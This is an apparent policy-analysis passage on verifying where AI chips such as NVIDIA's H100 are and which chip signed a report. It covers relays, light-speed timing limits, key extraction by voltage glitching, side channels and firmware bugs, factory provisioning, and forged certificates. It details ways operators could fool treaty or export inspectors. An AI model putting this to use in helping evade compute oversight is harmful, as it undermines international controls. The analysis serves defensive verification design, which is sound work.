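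These schemes register CPUs, but an inspector could register GPUs in the same way, using their device identity keys. The inspector could then detect reports from any machine that isn't on the list, but not a relay to a machine that is. In the 1,000-GPU example, the 100 sold GPUs are still on the inspector's list, so their replies match. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach acknowledge the same weakness in Proof of Cloud. A dishonest operator could take an approved machine out of its data centre, and it would still pass until its approval expired or the provider updated its records.

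The schemes also depend on the data-centre company being honest. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking its own servers. That argument is persuasive for a hospital renting a GPU from a large company, but much less so if a government suspects the company itself of smuggling, or if the company belongs to a state that may want to break a treaty it has signed.

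For that purpose, the Proof of Cloud Alliance is a better model. Several independent organisations keep a shared registry that links processor identifiers to physical locations, and new entries need a majority vote. According to Sakurai, the evidence for an entry can include a visit by members or radio tags that reveal tampering. Sakurai considers this expensive compared with letting each organisation sign for itself. However, it gives an inspector evidence that doesn't come from the operator.

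### Timing the reply

A time limit can expose a distant relay even if the operator is dishonest, because no signal travels faster than light. Suppose a trusted server, which engineers call a landmark, sends a nonce to a chip and receives the signed reply after a time *T*. The chip takes a time *p* to produce the signature. If the chip is a distance *d* away and signals travel at speed *v*, the journey there and back takes at least 2*d*/*v*. Indirect cables and busy routers can only add to this, so

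*T* ≥ 2*d*/*v* + *p*

Rearranging gives an upper limit on the distance:

*d* ≤ *v* × (*T* − *p*) / 2

In optical fibre, light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark in Tokyo receives a reply after 62 milliseconds and the chip takes 50 milliseconds to sign, the chip is at most 200 × (62 − 50) / 2 = 1,200 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 1,760 kilometres from Tokyo, so the chip can't be there.

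The result depends on both assumptions. If the chip could actually sign in 40 milliseconds, the limit would rise to 2,200 kilometres, and Shanghai would again be a possible location. Each millisecond of uncertainty about the signing time adds 100 kilometres to the limit, so the verifier should use the shortest time in which the chip could possibly sign, not the average. A radio link would also raise the limit, because radio signals travel through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond. With the original times, the limit would be 1,800 kilometres, just enough to include Shanghai.

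The operator must not be able to predict the nonce. Otherwise, a distant chip could sign it early and a nearby computer could deliver the reply on time.

An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, but can't make it seem closer than the formula allows, so only a fast reply is good evidence of where the chip is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* uses timing only to reject false claims about location. For example, a claim that a chip is in Tokyo must be false if the chip answers a landmark in London faster than light could make the round trip between the two cities.

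With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the precision of timing methods as roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres. GPS is much more precise, but someone can fake its signals with about $200 of equipment. The institute estimates that a timing system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

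The more precise methods usually estimate distance from typical internet speeds, which are slower than light in a straight fibre. IAPS warns that an operator with a private fibre line could beat these estimates by sending signals faster than the verifier expects. The formula above isn't vulnerable to this if *v* is the true maximum speed, but it gives a larger circle, and a verifier facing a wealthy opponent would have to accept that loss of precision.

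Timing would expose the relay in the 1,000-GPU example if the buyer were far enough away. If the 100 sold GPUs were 3,000 kilometres from the data centre, forwarding the challenges through fibre would add at least 30 milliseconds, which a nearby landmark should detect. If they were only 50 kilometres away, the relay might add as little as half a millisecond, which would be hard to tell from ordinary network variation. A time limit is therefore more useful for detecting that a GPU has left the region than that it has left the building.

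Avellar and Grunewald rate timing checks as highly effective and recommend using them first, followed by video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. The checks reveal little while GPUs are switched off in transit or in a warehouse.

Even a very precise measurement would locate only the chip that signed, because *T* and *p* describe one short exchange with that chip. A registered GPU in Tokyo could answer every challenge on time while unregistered GPUs in Shanghai trained the model, and the landmark would still calculate 1,200 kilometres. The distance limit can also apply to the work if the customer sends the data through an encrypted session that ends inside the registered GPU and the GPU's firmware doesn't pass the decrypted data to other chips.

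## How keys can be taken out of a chip, and what a thief can then do

A relay works only while the sold GPU is switched on and connected. If the operator first copies the device identity key out of the GPU, any computer with the copy can sign that GPU's reports, and the operator no longer needs the GPU.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly reported extracting an identity key from a data-centre GPU. This is only mildly reassuring, because a government that had done it would probably keep quiet, and few independent researchers can afford to ruin boards that cost tens of thousands of dollars. Researchers have extracted keys from other security chips, and in autumn 2026 they described two attacks on the chip inside NVIDIA's A100, the H100's predecessor.

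### Reaching a secret on the die

The methods differ in how much they disturb the chip. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) describes some attacks that leave the package closed, others that open part of it to let in laser light, and others that touch or alter the circuit. More invasive attacks generally take more skill and are more likely to ruin the chip.

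The most direct method is to open the package and look at the memory that holds the key. In January 2025, Raspberry Pi announced the results of a contest with a $20,000 prize for extracting a secret from its RP2350, a cheap microcontroller. The RP2350 keeps secrets in antifuses, which can be programmed only once and then conduct electricity. The security company IOActive read them with a focused ion beam, a laboratory instrument that scans a chip with charged particles and can also cut or rewire its circuits. An attacker can also expose an internal wire and touch it with a fine needle to read a key as it travels along the wire.

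The H100 would be harder to attack in this way because TSMC makes it on a 4-nanometre-class process. Features on chips made with processes below 7 nanometres are too small for most common ion-beam editing tools, according to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for building usage licences into AI chips. This protects the fuses less than the logic, because fuses are usually much larger than the transistors around them.

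Optical attacks read a chip while it is powered. Silicon lets infrared light through, so an attacker can scan a laser across the back of the chip and learn from the reflections which transistors are on. Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues used this method in 2021 on three hardware platforms that serve as roots of trust in commercial products. Without needing to know the circuit layout, they trained software on measurements from a device whose key they knew, then used it to recover the unknown keys of other devices. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) cites this work and ion beams as possible threats to the keys in NVIDIA's GPUs.

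An attacker can also extract keys by making the chip malfunction. A brief drop in the supply voltage or a flash of laser light can make a processor skip an instruction, such as one that rejects unsigned firmware. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren, Jacob and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack of this kind on the security processor inside AMD's server CPUs. The processor then ran the researchers' code, which let them extract the keys behind its attestation reports. The attack worked on all three generations of AMD processor that supported encrypted virtual machines at the time.

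*Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, November 2026) describes a voltage attack on the GA100, the die in NVIDIA's A100. The same die is in NVIDIA's CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency-mining card with most of its memory disabled. The attack let Kate blow any fuse on the die. A blown fuse cannot practically be restored, so blowing one should only add restrictions, but on the GA100 blowing some fuses removes them. Kate turned an 8 GB mining card into an 80 GB card that ran about 1.2 times as fast as a retail A100, although *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* (Amir, 2026) points out that the speed comparison depends on a single benchmark. Another researcher had found the same flaw independently, and Kate told NVIDIA before publishing.

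Kate reported changing fuses but did not report reading a key from them. The result is still relevant to the H100, which keeps its identity key in fuses, because it shows that one person could defeat NVIDIA's fuse protections on the previous generation. NVIDIA may have fixed the weakness in the H100.

Side-channel attacks extract a key by measuring a chip while it works normally. A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary with the data it is processing, and if they vary with the private key during signing, someone who records them may be able to calculate the key. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab extracted a key this way from an Infineon chip inside the YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to accounts. His attack, EUCLEAK, required about $11,000 of equipment and a few minutes of recording. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 security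 certifications.

The H100 also uses elliptic-curve signatures, though there is no public evidence that it has the same flaw. It signs with its attestation key whenever a verifier requests a report, so an attacker can collect as many recordings as they like. It signs the attestation key's certificate with the identity key at each full reset, so collecting recordings of the identity key in use would be slower, but an owner can reset a GPU thousands of times. According to Wang and Oswald, GPUs tend to give off stronger signals than CPUs because they use more power. This may not help an attacker much, since a small security processor does the signing and the rest of the GPU may mask its signals.

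Exploiting a firmware or processor bug is the cheapest way to extract keys because it needs no laboratory. The ÆPIC Leak, a flaw in Intel processors, let software read old data left in part of a register. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), an attacker could extract secrets and forge attestation reports using only software.

NVIDIA has tried to make bugs in its GPU firmware harder to find. Nertney writes that the company has encrypted the firmware since the T4, an earlier GPU, so that attackers could not easily study it. This protection failed on the GA100. In *FACEB13D exploit*, a conference talk in Darmstadt, Krohn (2026) explained that NVIDIA distributes a production version and a test version of each piece of firmware. The encryption left repeated patterns visible, which helped Krohn's team discover that the key for the test versions was a rearranged form of a well-known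 constant. The decrypted code contained a memory-overflow bug, which the team exploited to unlock the mining card's full computing speed and 64 gigabytes of memory. Krohn, too, reported no stolen identity key, but a similar bug on any chip could expose a key if the buggy code is allowed to use it.

### What NVIDIA promises

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists attacks that the GPUs' confidential mode should resist, including software attacks, attempts to reinstall old software, attacks on the cryptography and "basic physical attacks". It lists "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service as out of scope. The 2023 version had the same lists, so NVIDIA did not promise more protection when it added Blackwell.

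The paper doesn't define "sophisticated". Its example of a basic attack is an interposer that records traffic on the PCIe connection or the computer's memory bus. NVIDIA encrypts data crossing the PCIe connection, and it disables the GPU's main hardware debugging port in confidential mode. Gu and colleagues interpret the excluded attacks as those that involve opening the package to probe the GPU's internal connections or the memory beside it.

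Voltage glitches fall between basic and sophisticated attacks. An attacker can carry them out with cheap equipment and without opening the chip's package, but needs precise timing and physical access to the board. An inspector who relies on the H100's key would want NVIDIA to say in writing which category it puts them in.

The exclusion means that a customer who suffers such an attack can't complain that the product failed to do what NVIDIA promised. It isn't an admission that the attacks work. As with TEE.fail, guards and locked doors can make up for the missing protection for a cloud customer but not for an inspector, because in an inspection the suspected thief can take a GPU to a laboratory for months.

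### How hard would it be?

Analysts of international AI agreements regard key extraction as the central weakness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls protecting the private key the "main security issue" for checking a chip's location remotely. The paper says it is unclear how well NVIDIA has secured the H100's key, and that existing chips are "likely insecure" against the most capable governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, warns that any check built into the chip faces severe security challenges, and says that states may have to replace insecure AI chips.

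The main counterargument, from Gu and colleagues, is that opening a modern GPU to probe it has a high chance of permanently damaging the silicon, because the GPU has many layers of packaging, dense connections and protective coatings. Each H100 also has its own key, so extracting one chip's key doesn't give a thief the key to any other.

Neither side has reported trying to extract a key from an H100. Scher and Thiergart base their judgement on the lack of any sign that the chips have been through extremely rigorous testing, and they admit it is difficult to be confident. Gu and colleagues make their point while explaining which attacks they left out of their study. The packaging argument is sound only for attacks that open the package. Kate's mining cards still worked after the voltage attack, and a side-channel or firmware attack need not damage the chip either.

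How much separate keys help depends on how much of the work a thief must repeat for each chip. All H100s have the same basic circuit design, so a thief has to find the key's location, the right moment for a glitch or a usable bug only once. If NVIDIA encrypts the fused key with a second key that is the same in every H100, the thief has to find that second key only once too. Krachenfels and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration of this, using their work on a training device to read other devices. The equipment may also become cheaper, as it did for attacks on server memory after TEE.fail.

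Suppose, using invented numbers, that a smuggler spends $3 million developing an attack and $5,000 per GPU carrying it out, and that each GPU is worth $30,000. The smuggler wants to sell the GPUs but keep using their keys to answer the inspector. If extraction destroys a GPU, the smuggler still gets the key but can't sell the GPU. The table gives the total cost, including ruined GPUs, divided by the number left to sell.

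| GPUs attacked | Cost per saleable GPU if half die | Cost per saleable GPU if none die |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100,000 | $35,000 |
| 1,000 | $46,000 | $8,000 |
| 10,000 | $40,600 | $5,300 |

For export control, whether the GPU survives key extraction matters more than how much the first extraction costs. If extraction destroys half the GPUs, the smuggler loses money at any scale unless buyers pay well above the normal price. If it destroys none, the attack is cheap for anyone with a thousand GPUs.

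### What one key is worth

A single key may be enough for other purposes, even if extracting it destroys the GPU. A cloud customer usually accepts any genuine H100. A thief with one H100's key could write a program that poses as that GPU, completes the encrypted key exchange and receives the customer's data in readable form. The thief could then use the same key against other customers. A spy agency might pay millions of dollars for such access.

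An inspector who has a list of registered GPU identities is harder to fool, because each key can impersonate only one GPU on the list. An operator who sold 100 GPUs would need the keys from all 100 to hide the sale.

A treaty that limits what GPUs may do, as well as how many there are, would give a state another reason to steal keys. Suppose the treaty requires firmware that logs every training run. A state could destroy one registered GPU to get its key, replace it with an unregistered GPU running altered firmware, and use the key to sign reports that the new GPU is running the approved firmware. The state would have the same number of GPUs as before, but one of them could do training runs without logging them. Losing a $30,000 GPU would hardly discourage a government.

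### Which secret leaks

How long the damage lasts depends on which of the chip's secrets the thief obtains.

| Stolen secret | What the thief can sign | What stops the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation key | Reports from one chip running one set of firmware | Verifiers stop accepting that firmware |
| An intermediate CDI | Reports from that chip with any firmware above the compromised layer | A patch to that layer or a lower one, after which verifiers reject the old version |
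| Unique device secret | Reports from that chip with any firmware, including future versions | Verifiers stop trusting the chip |
| The H100's identity key | Certificates for new attestation keys, listing any firmware | Verifiers stop trusting the chip |

A stolen H100 attestation key still works after the chip restarts. Nertney says the chip generates the key "deterministically", so the same firmware always produces the same key. A firmware update changes the key, as in DICE, so an inspector can demand one to test whether the operator still has the GPU. An operator who has sold the GPU and kept only its attestation key can't produce a valid report after the update. Regular compulsory updates would limit how long an operator could use a stolen key to hide a missing GPU.

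An operator with the identity key would pass that test. The operator could generate a new key pair on a laptop, write a certificate listing the new firmware's hash, and sign the certificate with the stolen key. The real GPU would not be involved, and the verifier would see a normal update.

If the H100 derives its attestation keys from a separate fused secret, stealing only that secret would be slightly less useful. The thief could compute the attestation key for any firmware version, but would also need a certificate signed by the identity key, which signs only for firmware that the GPU has started. Before selling the GPU, the operator could start it once with each approved version and save the certificates. This would work until the inspector required a version that NVIDIA released after the sale.

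Buhren and colleagues found that they could use secrets extracted from AMD's processors to compute valid attestation keys for any firmware version. A thief can download the matching certificates from AMD's public service, without needing the chip to produce them.

### Why a time limit doesn't catch a copied key

A response-time check detects the delay when a nonce has to travel to a distant GPU and back. An operator who has copied the GPU's key can avoid that delay by signing the nonce on another machine. For example, the operator can sell a GPU located in Tokyo to a buyer in Shanghai and leave an ordinary server in Tokyo to sign the replies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a similar attack, in which an owner loads the key onto another chip, and concludes that timing checks require keys that chip owners cannot read.

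The server could even be outside Tokyo. In the earlier example, the GPU took 50 milliseconds to sign and the landmark received the reply after 62, which put the GPU within 1,200 kilometres. An ordinary server can produce the same kind of signature in about a millisecond, so it could be 200 × (62 − 1) / 2 = 6,100 kilometres away and still reply in 62 milliseconds. A verifier who suspected key theft would have to assume a signing time close to zero, and the resulting circle would cover much of Asia.

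Challenging all the registered GPUs at the same moment wouldn't help either, since one server could hold all the stolen keys and answer for each of them.

Plugging the boards into the inspector's own isolated computer would still expose a swap, because a replacement H100 has its own key in its fuses. Even with the ability to blow any fuse, an operator could change bits in only one direction. If the fuses hold the key as a plain 384-bit number, the chance that blowing more of them could turn one chip's key into another's is (3/4)³⁸⁴, or about 1 in 10⁴⁸. To hide the swap, the operator would have to add hardware to the board that answers for the GPU, and the inspector might see it.

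### Making extraction harder

Chip designers can add sensors that detect unusual voltages, clock signals or light and reset the chip before any secrets leak. The RP2350 has voltage glitch detectors, but entrants in the Raspberry Pi contest still extracted its secret, some by disturbing the supply voltage and one with a laser. Sensors make attacks harder, but they may miss disturbances the designers didn't anticipate.

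*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends defending against side channels with signing code that always takes the same time and circuits that even out power use and emissions. It also suggests placing many security blocks on each chip, each with a different secret, so that a thief has to extract every secret. NVIDIA could perhaps fix the signing code in existing GPUs with a firmware update, if the code isn't in read-only memory. New sensors and circuits would require new chips.

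A physical unclonable function (PUF) removes the need to store the key while the power is off. It measures tiny differences between circuits, which vary from chip to chip, and turns them into a number. The chip recomputes this number each time it needs the key, so someone who opens an unpowered chip finds no key stored in fuses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that an attacker might still use a probe or a laser to read the secret as it passes through wires and registers while the chip is computing the key. A PUF that can produce many different keys reduces this exposure, but a device identity key has to stay the same for years, so the chip must recompute it repeatedly.

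A physical unclonable function (PUF) doesn't show that the rest of the chip is sound. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) notes that somebody could alter other circuits without changing the PUF's key, unless the key depended on the entire circuit.

The most ambitious proposal is to seal the GPU in an enclosure that destroys its secrets when someone tries to break in. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an enclosure that also contains a small "guarantee processor", which all the GPU's traffic passes through. If the enclosure detects tampering, it wipes the private key that signs the device's claims, and it can also permanently disable the GPU by blowing many tiny fuses on it. The tamper response is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

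Existing H100s pose a problem for this design because their identity keys are in fuses, which can't be erased like ordinary memory. An enclosure added later would probably need a new key in its own erasable memory, and inspectors would have to register that key instead of NVIDIA's. False alarms would also create work, because a GPU that lost its key after a knock in transit would look just like a replaced one, and an inspector would have to examine it in person.

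Scher and Thiergart estimate that enclosures of this kind would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips. They expect a more secure AI chip to take at least two years to develop and then more than another year to replace most chips in use. They add that each side would have to be sure that the other had not built a backdoor for extracting the key into the enclosure or its processor.

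## How keys are certified at the factory, and what follows if that step is compromised

A chip gets its secret and its certificate at the factory, in a step called provisioning. Extracting the key from a finished H100 may require a laboratory and may ruin the GPU. The same key can be much easier to copy during provisioning, because the chip's test interfaces are still open and, in some designs, the key also exists for a while on a computer outside the chip. The factory also decides which public keys get a certificate, so someone who controls that decision can create identities for chips that don't exist.

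### From wafer to finished chip

A foundry makes many copies of a chip, called dies, on one wafer of silicon, and a second company often packages and tests them. Chowdhury, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), who work at Intel, describe a certificate service for such outsourced plants. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* advises chipmakers that build Caliptra into their products, and OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* comes from another open-source project for security chips. They differ in the details, but a typical sequence is:

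1. **Wafer test.** A machine places probes on each die and tests its circuits. The test interfaces reach deep into the chip, so it should not contain any secrets yet. According to OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*, the hardware refuses to accept certain root secrets at this stage.
2. **Locking for transport.** The tester writes password-like tokens into the chip's fuses and can then lock the test interfaces. Someone who steals a locked wafer on its way to the packaging plant can't reopen them without a token.
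3. **Installing the secret.** At the plant, the tester unlocks the chip and moves it to a manufacturing state. The chip then generates its unique device secret (UDS) or receives one from outside.
4. **Reading out the public key.** The chip derives its identity key pair and outputs the public key, usually in a certificate request.
5. **Signing.** The request goes to the factory's CA, which keeps its private key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant computer that signs data without revealing the key.
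6. **Storing the certificate.** The tester writes the certificate into the chip, or the maker keeps it on a server.
7. **Closing the test interfaces.** The tester moves the chip to its production state. A Caliptra chip records each state in fuses, so it can't go back to an earlier one.

Quantum-resistant signatures are harder to store. An ML-DSA-87 signature takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for a 384-bit elliptic-curve signature. Caliptra therefore keeps only a few certificate details in its fuses and rebuilds the certificate when it starts, using a signature from ordinary storage elsewhere.

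Signing is the weakest point in the sequence because a new chip has no certified key with which to answer a challenge from the CA, as it later will when a verifier challenges it. The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (Palmer, 2023) therefore omits a challenge from its provisioning requirements and relies on a secure room and a secure connection, so the CA in effect certifies a key because it came from the right test socket.

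Chowdhury and colleagues keep the CA out of the packaging plant. The plant sends a signed list of public keys to a separate facility, whose root CA can be in a room with no network connection. Someone who broke into the plant would not find a CA key. However, the signing facility builds the certificate requests from the list and never handles the chips, so an attacker who could sign a false list could have any key certified.

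### Three sources for the secret

If the maker injects the secret, a machine outside the chip generates it and the tester writes it into the chip. Palmer explains that manufacturers often prefer this because an external machine works faster than the chip. It can also generate the identity key pair and certificate together, without waiting for the chip to send a public key. But at least one copy of the secret then exists outside the chip. The H100's secret seems to be injected, since NVIDIA's white paper describes destroying copies of the private key.

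Encryption reduces the number of people who could copy an injected secret. In OpenTitan's version of injection, the chip first generates a temporary key pair, and a secure computer on the factory floor encrypts the secret so that only that chip can decrypt it. The tester that relays the encrypted secret cannot decrypt it, but the secure computer still has access to the unencrypted secret.

Injecting only the UDS and letting the chip derive its identity key doesn't help, because anyone with the UDS can derive the same key. Caliptra encrypts the stored UDS with a key built into the chip's circuits. The Open Compute Project still tells chipmakers to consider whether someone involved in injection could use that key to decrypt the UDS, or could inject the same UDS into several chips.

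A chip can avoid injection by generating its own secret from electrical noise. Palmer recommends this, and Caliptra 2 can do it by reading 512 bits from its internal random number generator. Someone could still copy the secret afterwards through an open test interface. *ZTEE*, an essay on untrusted supply chains by the blockchain research company Flashbots, warns that as many as ten parties may have access to a chip during packaging, testing and delivery. It suggests wiring the secret's storage so that only the random number generator can write to it, and only after every other way of reading the generator is disabled.

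A physical unclonable function (PUF) has to produce the same key every time, but its readings of the chip's circuits change slightly with temperature, voltage and age. A 5% error rate in a 256-bit reading would mean about 13 wrong bits, and even one would produce a completely different key. Designers therefore usually take a reference reading at the factory and store correction data that the chip uses to repair later readings. Someone who can record the reference reading can work out the key, so Chowdhury and colleagues overstate the protection when they call PUF keys "unextractable".

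| | Injected secret | Secret generated on the chip | Secret from a PUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A machine outside the chip | Electrical noise | Manufacturing variation |
| Who could keep a copy | Whoever runs that machine, or intercepts an unencrypted secret | Someone with test access after the chip generates it | Someone with test access during the reference reading |
| How the maker can check its quality | Test all the secrets together | Sample the generator, or compare many public keys | Compare readings from many chips |

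A dishonest designer could defeat all three. The designer could add a hidden circuit that reveals the secret, or build a "random" generator that encrypts a counter with a key only the designer knows. Its output would pass every statistical test, but the designer could predict it.

### Two thefts of copied secrets

In March 2011, the security company RSA disclosed that attackers had stolen information about SecurID, its system of small tokens that display a new login code every minute or so. Each token contains a secret seed, which the customer's server also needs to check the code, and RSA kept copies of these seeds. That June, RSA confirmed in a letter to customers that someone had used the stolen information in an attempted attack on the defence company Lockheed Martin. RSA offered many customers replacement tokens, and its parent company, EMC, reported a charge of about $66 million for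 the response.

A device identity key doesn't require a store of secrets like this one, because a verifier needs only the public key. A maker that injects secrets and keeps copies would create the same danger unnecessarily. Recovery would also be much harder, because an H100's owner can't replace a key in the GPU's fuses, whereas RSA could send a customer a new token.

The second case involves Gemalto, then the largest maker of SIM cards. In *The Great SIM Heist* (2015), The Intercept published documents in which British intelligence described collecting SIM keys with American help. The spies searched the emails and file transfers of companies that moved keys between card factories and phone networks. In March 2010, they intercepted nearly 100,000 keys belonging to phone users in Somalia. Gemalto investigated and concluded that an intelligence operation had "probably happened". It said the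 intruders had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale from them.

SIM keys have to travel because the phone network needs a copy. A chip that generates its own secret sends out only a public key, which is of no use to an eavesdropper, so the factory has to protect public-key files mainly against alteration. The SIM case is still a warning for makers that inject secrets, because the spies could look for keys in transit instead of breaking into a chip or an HSM. They also worked for governments, which are the most likely opponents of a treaty inspector.

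### Secrets that were not random enough

A poor random number generator can expose every chip that uses it without anyone copying a secret. Suppose a fault leaves each chip with only *k* unpredictable bits. Among *N* chips, the expected number of pairs with the same secret is about

*N*² / 2^(*k*+1)

If each key were generated from only 32 unpredictable bits, a million chips would have about 116 matching pairs, and comparing their public keys would reveal the fault. With 48 bits, the expected number of matches falls to about 0.002, so the comparison would almost certainly find nothing. An attacker who understood the fault could still try all 2⁴⁸ possibilities, which is practical with a few powerful computers.

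Palmer gives this kind of fault as a reason to test secrets from many devices together, since each device might pass a test on its own. Palmer's example is *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards* (Bernstein, Chang and colleagues, 2013), which examined more than two million keys from Taiwan's national identity cards and recovered 184 private keys, many of them because the card shared a prime number with another card.

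ROCA, a flaw disclosed in 2017, was worse because it followed from a deliberate shortcut. An RSA key depends on two large secret primes, and a library in Infineon's security chips generated primes with a special structure to save time. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed that a 256-bit prime from the library contained only 99 bits of randomness. The researchers could calculate a 1,024-bit private key from its public key in at most three months on one processor core, and a 2,048-bit key in at most 100 years. An attacker can divide that work among thousands of cores. They found about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number could be hundreds of times higher.

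The chips affected by ROCA had passed security certification, and many generated their keys internally, as Palmer recommends. Internal generation protects keys from being copied, but it also makes mistakes harder to notice. The ROCA attack doesn't apply to the H100, whose elliptic-curve private key is a random number instead of a pair of primes. However, outsiders would find a predictable key harder to detect on the H100, because its public key would usually look ordinary, whereas ROCA left a pattern in the public keys that anyone could check for instantly.

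ROCA was also easier to repair than a similar flaw in an accelerator would be. Estonia let many holders of affected identity cards switch to elliptic-curve keys over the internet. A GPU with a weak identity key in its fuses would probably have to keep it.

### NVIDIA's factory authorities

A sound secret is of little use to a verifier if the wrong keys can also get certificates. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* gives the clearest public example of how the company controls this, in the chain for the TPMs in its network switch trays:

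| Level | What it certifies | Where NVIDIA keeps or runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity root | Itself and the TPM identity authority | A central NVIDIA signing service |
| TPM identity authority | The provisioning authorities | NVIDIA's headquarters |
| Provisioning authorities | The attestation key in each TPM | Manufacturing sites, with several at each |

The root signs rarely, so NVIDIA can protect it with slow, careful procedures. A provisioning authority must sign for each new device that reaches it, at a plant where many people work, which makes it the easiest of the three to attack. The H100's provisioner certificate probably has the same role for GPUs.

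Having several authorities at one site gives a thief more targets but limits the damage from each theft. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a site has four authorities and each has certified 50,000 trays. If a thief steals one authority's key, NVIDIA can stop trusting that authority without affecting the 150,000 trays certified by the other three.

The switch trays have another safeguard that the H100's certificate chain lacks. Each TPM also contains an endorsement key certified by the TPM's maker, whereas all five certificates in an H100's chain come from NVIDIA or the GPU itself. The endorsement key can decrypt messages but not sign them. A verifier can encrypt a random number so that the TPM will reveal it only if the attestation key is in the same TPM. A thief with NVIDIA's provisioning key but no genuine TPM would fail this test.

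### Why a forged certificate passes every check

A thief who obtains the private key of an authority that certifies H100s can generate an identity key pair on a laptop and sign a certificate for it with the stolen key. The laptop can then use the new identity key to certify an attestation key, and list the hash of approved H100 firmware in that certificate.

When a verifier sends a nonce, the laptop signs a report containing the nonce and NVIDIA's published measurements. Every signature is valid up to NVIDIA's real root, and all the hashes match. A service that checks only for revoked certificates finds no problem, because NVIDIA has no reason to revoke a certificate it does not know about.

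A verifier that accepts an improperly issued certificate is still working correctly, because a valid signature shows only that someone signed the message with the authority's private key. The verifier can't tell from the signature whether that person was entitled to use the key, or whether a GPU was in the test socket at the time.

An insider who controls the test equipment can get the same result without stealing anything. They could submit a laptop's public key as if it came from a chip, and the authority would sign it as usual. The Open Compute Project warns that Caliptra 1.0 doesn't prevent this by itself. In version 2, the chip adds an authentication code to its request, and the HSM checks the code before signing. OpenTitan uses a similar code. Its designers trust neither the foundry nor the packaging plant with secrets, but they assume the two won't collude to defeat the check.

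Forged certificates are most dangerous for a cloud customer, who accepts any GPU that appears genuine and might send private data to a laptop posing as one. An inspector with a list of registered keys would notice a new key, but a forgery could work if it was already in place when the inspector made the list. For example, an operator could present 1,000 boards, 100 of which contained a cheap computer with a forged identity, and keep 100 real H100s somewhere else. Every later check would match the list. The inspector could prevent this at registration by making each board do a calculation that only an H100 could finish in the time allowed.

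An operator who has a copy of a real GPU's secret doesn't have to fool the inspector at registration, because that GPU's public key is already on the list.

### Test keys in finished products

Engineers need keys for prototypes long before the factory is ready, and they often protect these keys poorly because no customer depends on them. *PKfail* (2024), by the security company Binarly, describes a case in which such keys reached customers. AMI, which writes startup firmware for PCs, supplied computer makers with a sample "platform key", the key at the top of the system that decides which software a PC may start. AMI expected the makers to replace it, but many shipped it even though its certificate included the words "DO NOT TRUST".

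The private half of an untrusted test key appeared in a public code repository, in a file with a four-character password. Anyone who had the key could make malicious startup software look approved on the affected computers. More than 10% of the firmware images in Binarly's collection used an untrusted test key. The oldest of these images dated from May 2012 and the newest from June 2024.

A platform key approves software and is the same on many computers, while a device identity key is unique to one chip. The nearest equivalent to PKfail for accelerators would therefore be a verifier that still trusted a test CA, whose private key might be on dozens of engineers' laptops. This would be easier to fix than PKfail because the verifier's owner could remove the test CA with a software update. But a production GPU whose only certificate came from the test CA would then fail verification and need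 a new certificate.

A warning label doesn't keep a test key out of a product. NVIDIA has had trouble with test material too, since the weak encryption of its test firmware helped Krohn's team break into the A100's chip. A maker can reduce the risk by having the final factory test reject any chip whose certificate doesn't lead to the production root.

### When the maker is the suspect

A government could order a chipmaker in its territory to certify extra keys, keep copies of injected secrets or sign altered firmware, and could forbid it to tell anyone. The false certificates would look exactly like real ones because the chipmaker's own equipment would produce them.

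A compromise at the factory matters most if two rival states rely on the same maker. Under an agreement between the United States and China, American officials might be able to get false identities for boards in American data centres. They might also use a copied secret to make it look as if a registered GPU in China had run forbidden firmware. China could deny the accusation, and the signature could not settle the dispute, because either the GPU or someone holding the copy could have made it. Genuine evidence would also be weaker if a copy might exist.

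Such distrust already exists. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a GPU the company designed for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors, but an inspector from China can't easily confirm this.

### How well the countermeasures work

No single precaution covers all these failures:

| Countermeasure | Copied secrets | Stolen factory key | Insider's extra keys | Compelled maker |
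|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSM | Helps if it also generates the secrets | Makes theft hard | Little help | No help |
| Split control | Some help | Some help | Helps | Helps only if outsiders take part |
| Generation on the chip | Removes the outside copy | No help | No help | Little help |
| Public log | No help | Helps if verifiers require it | Helps if someone spots the entry | Helps if outsiders watch it |
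| Production counts | No help | No help | Helps if the counts are honest | Helps only if outsiders do the counting |

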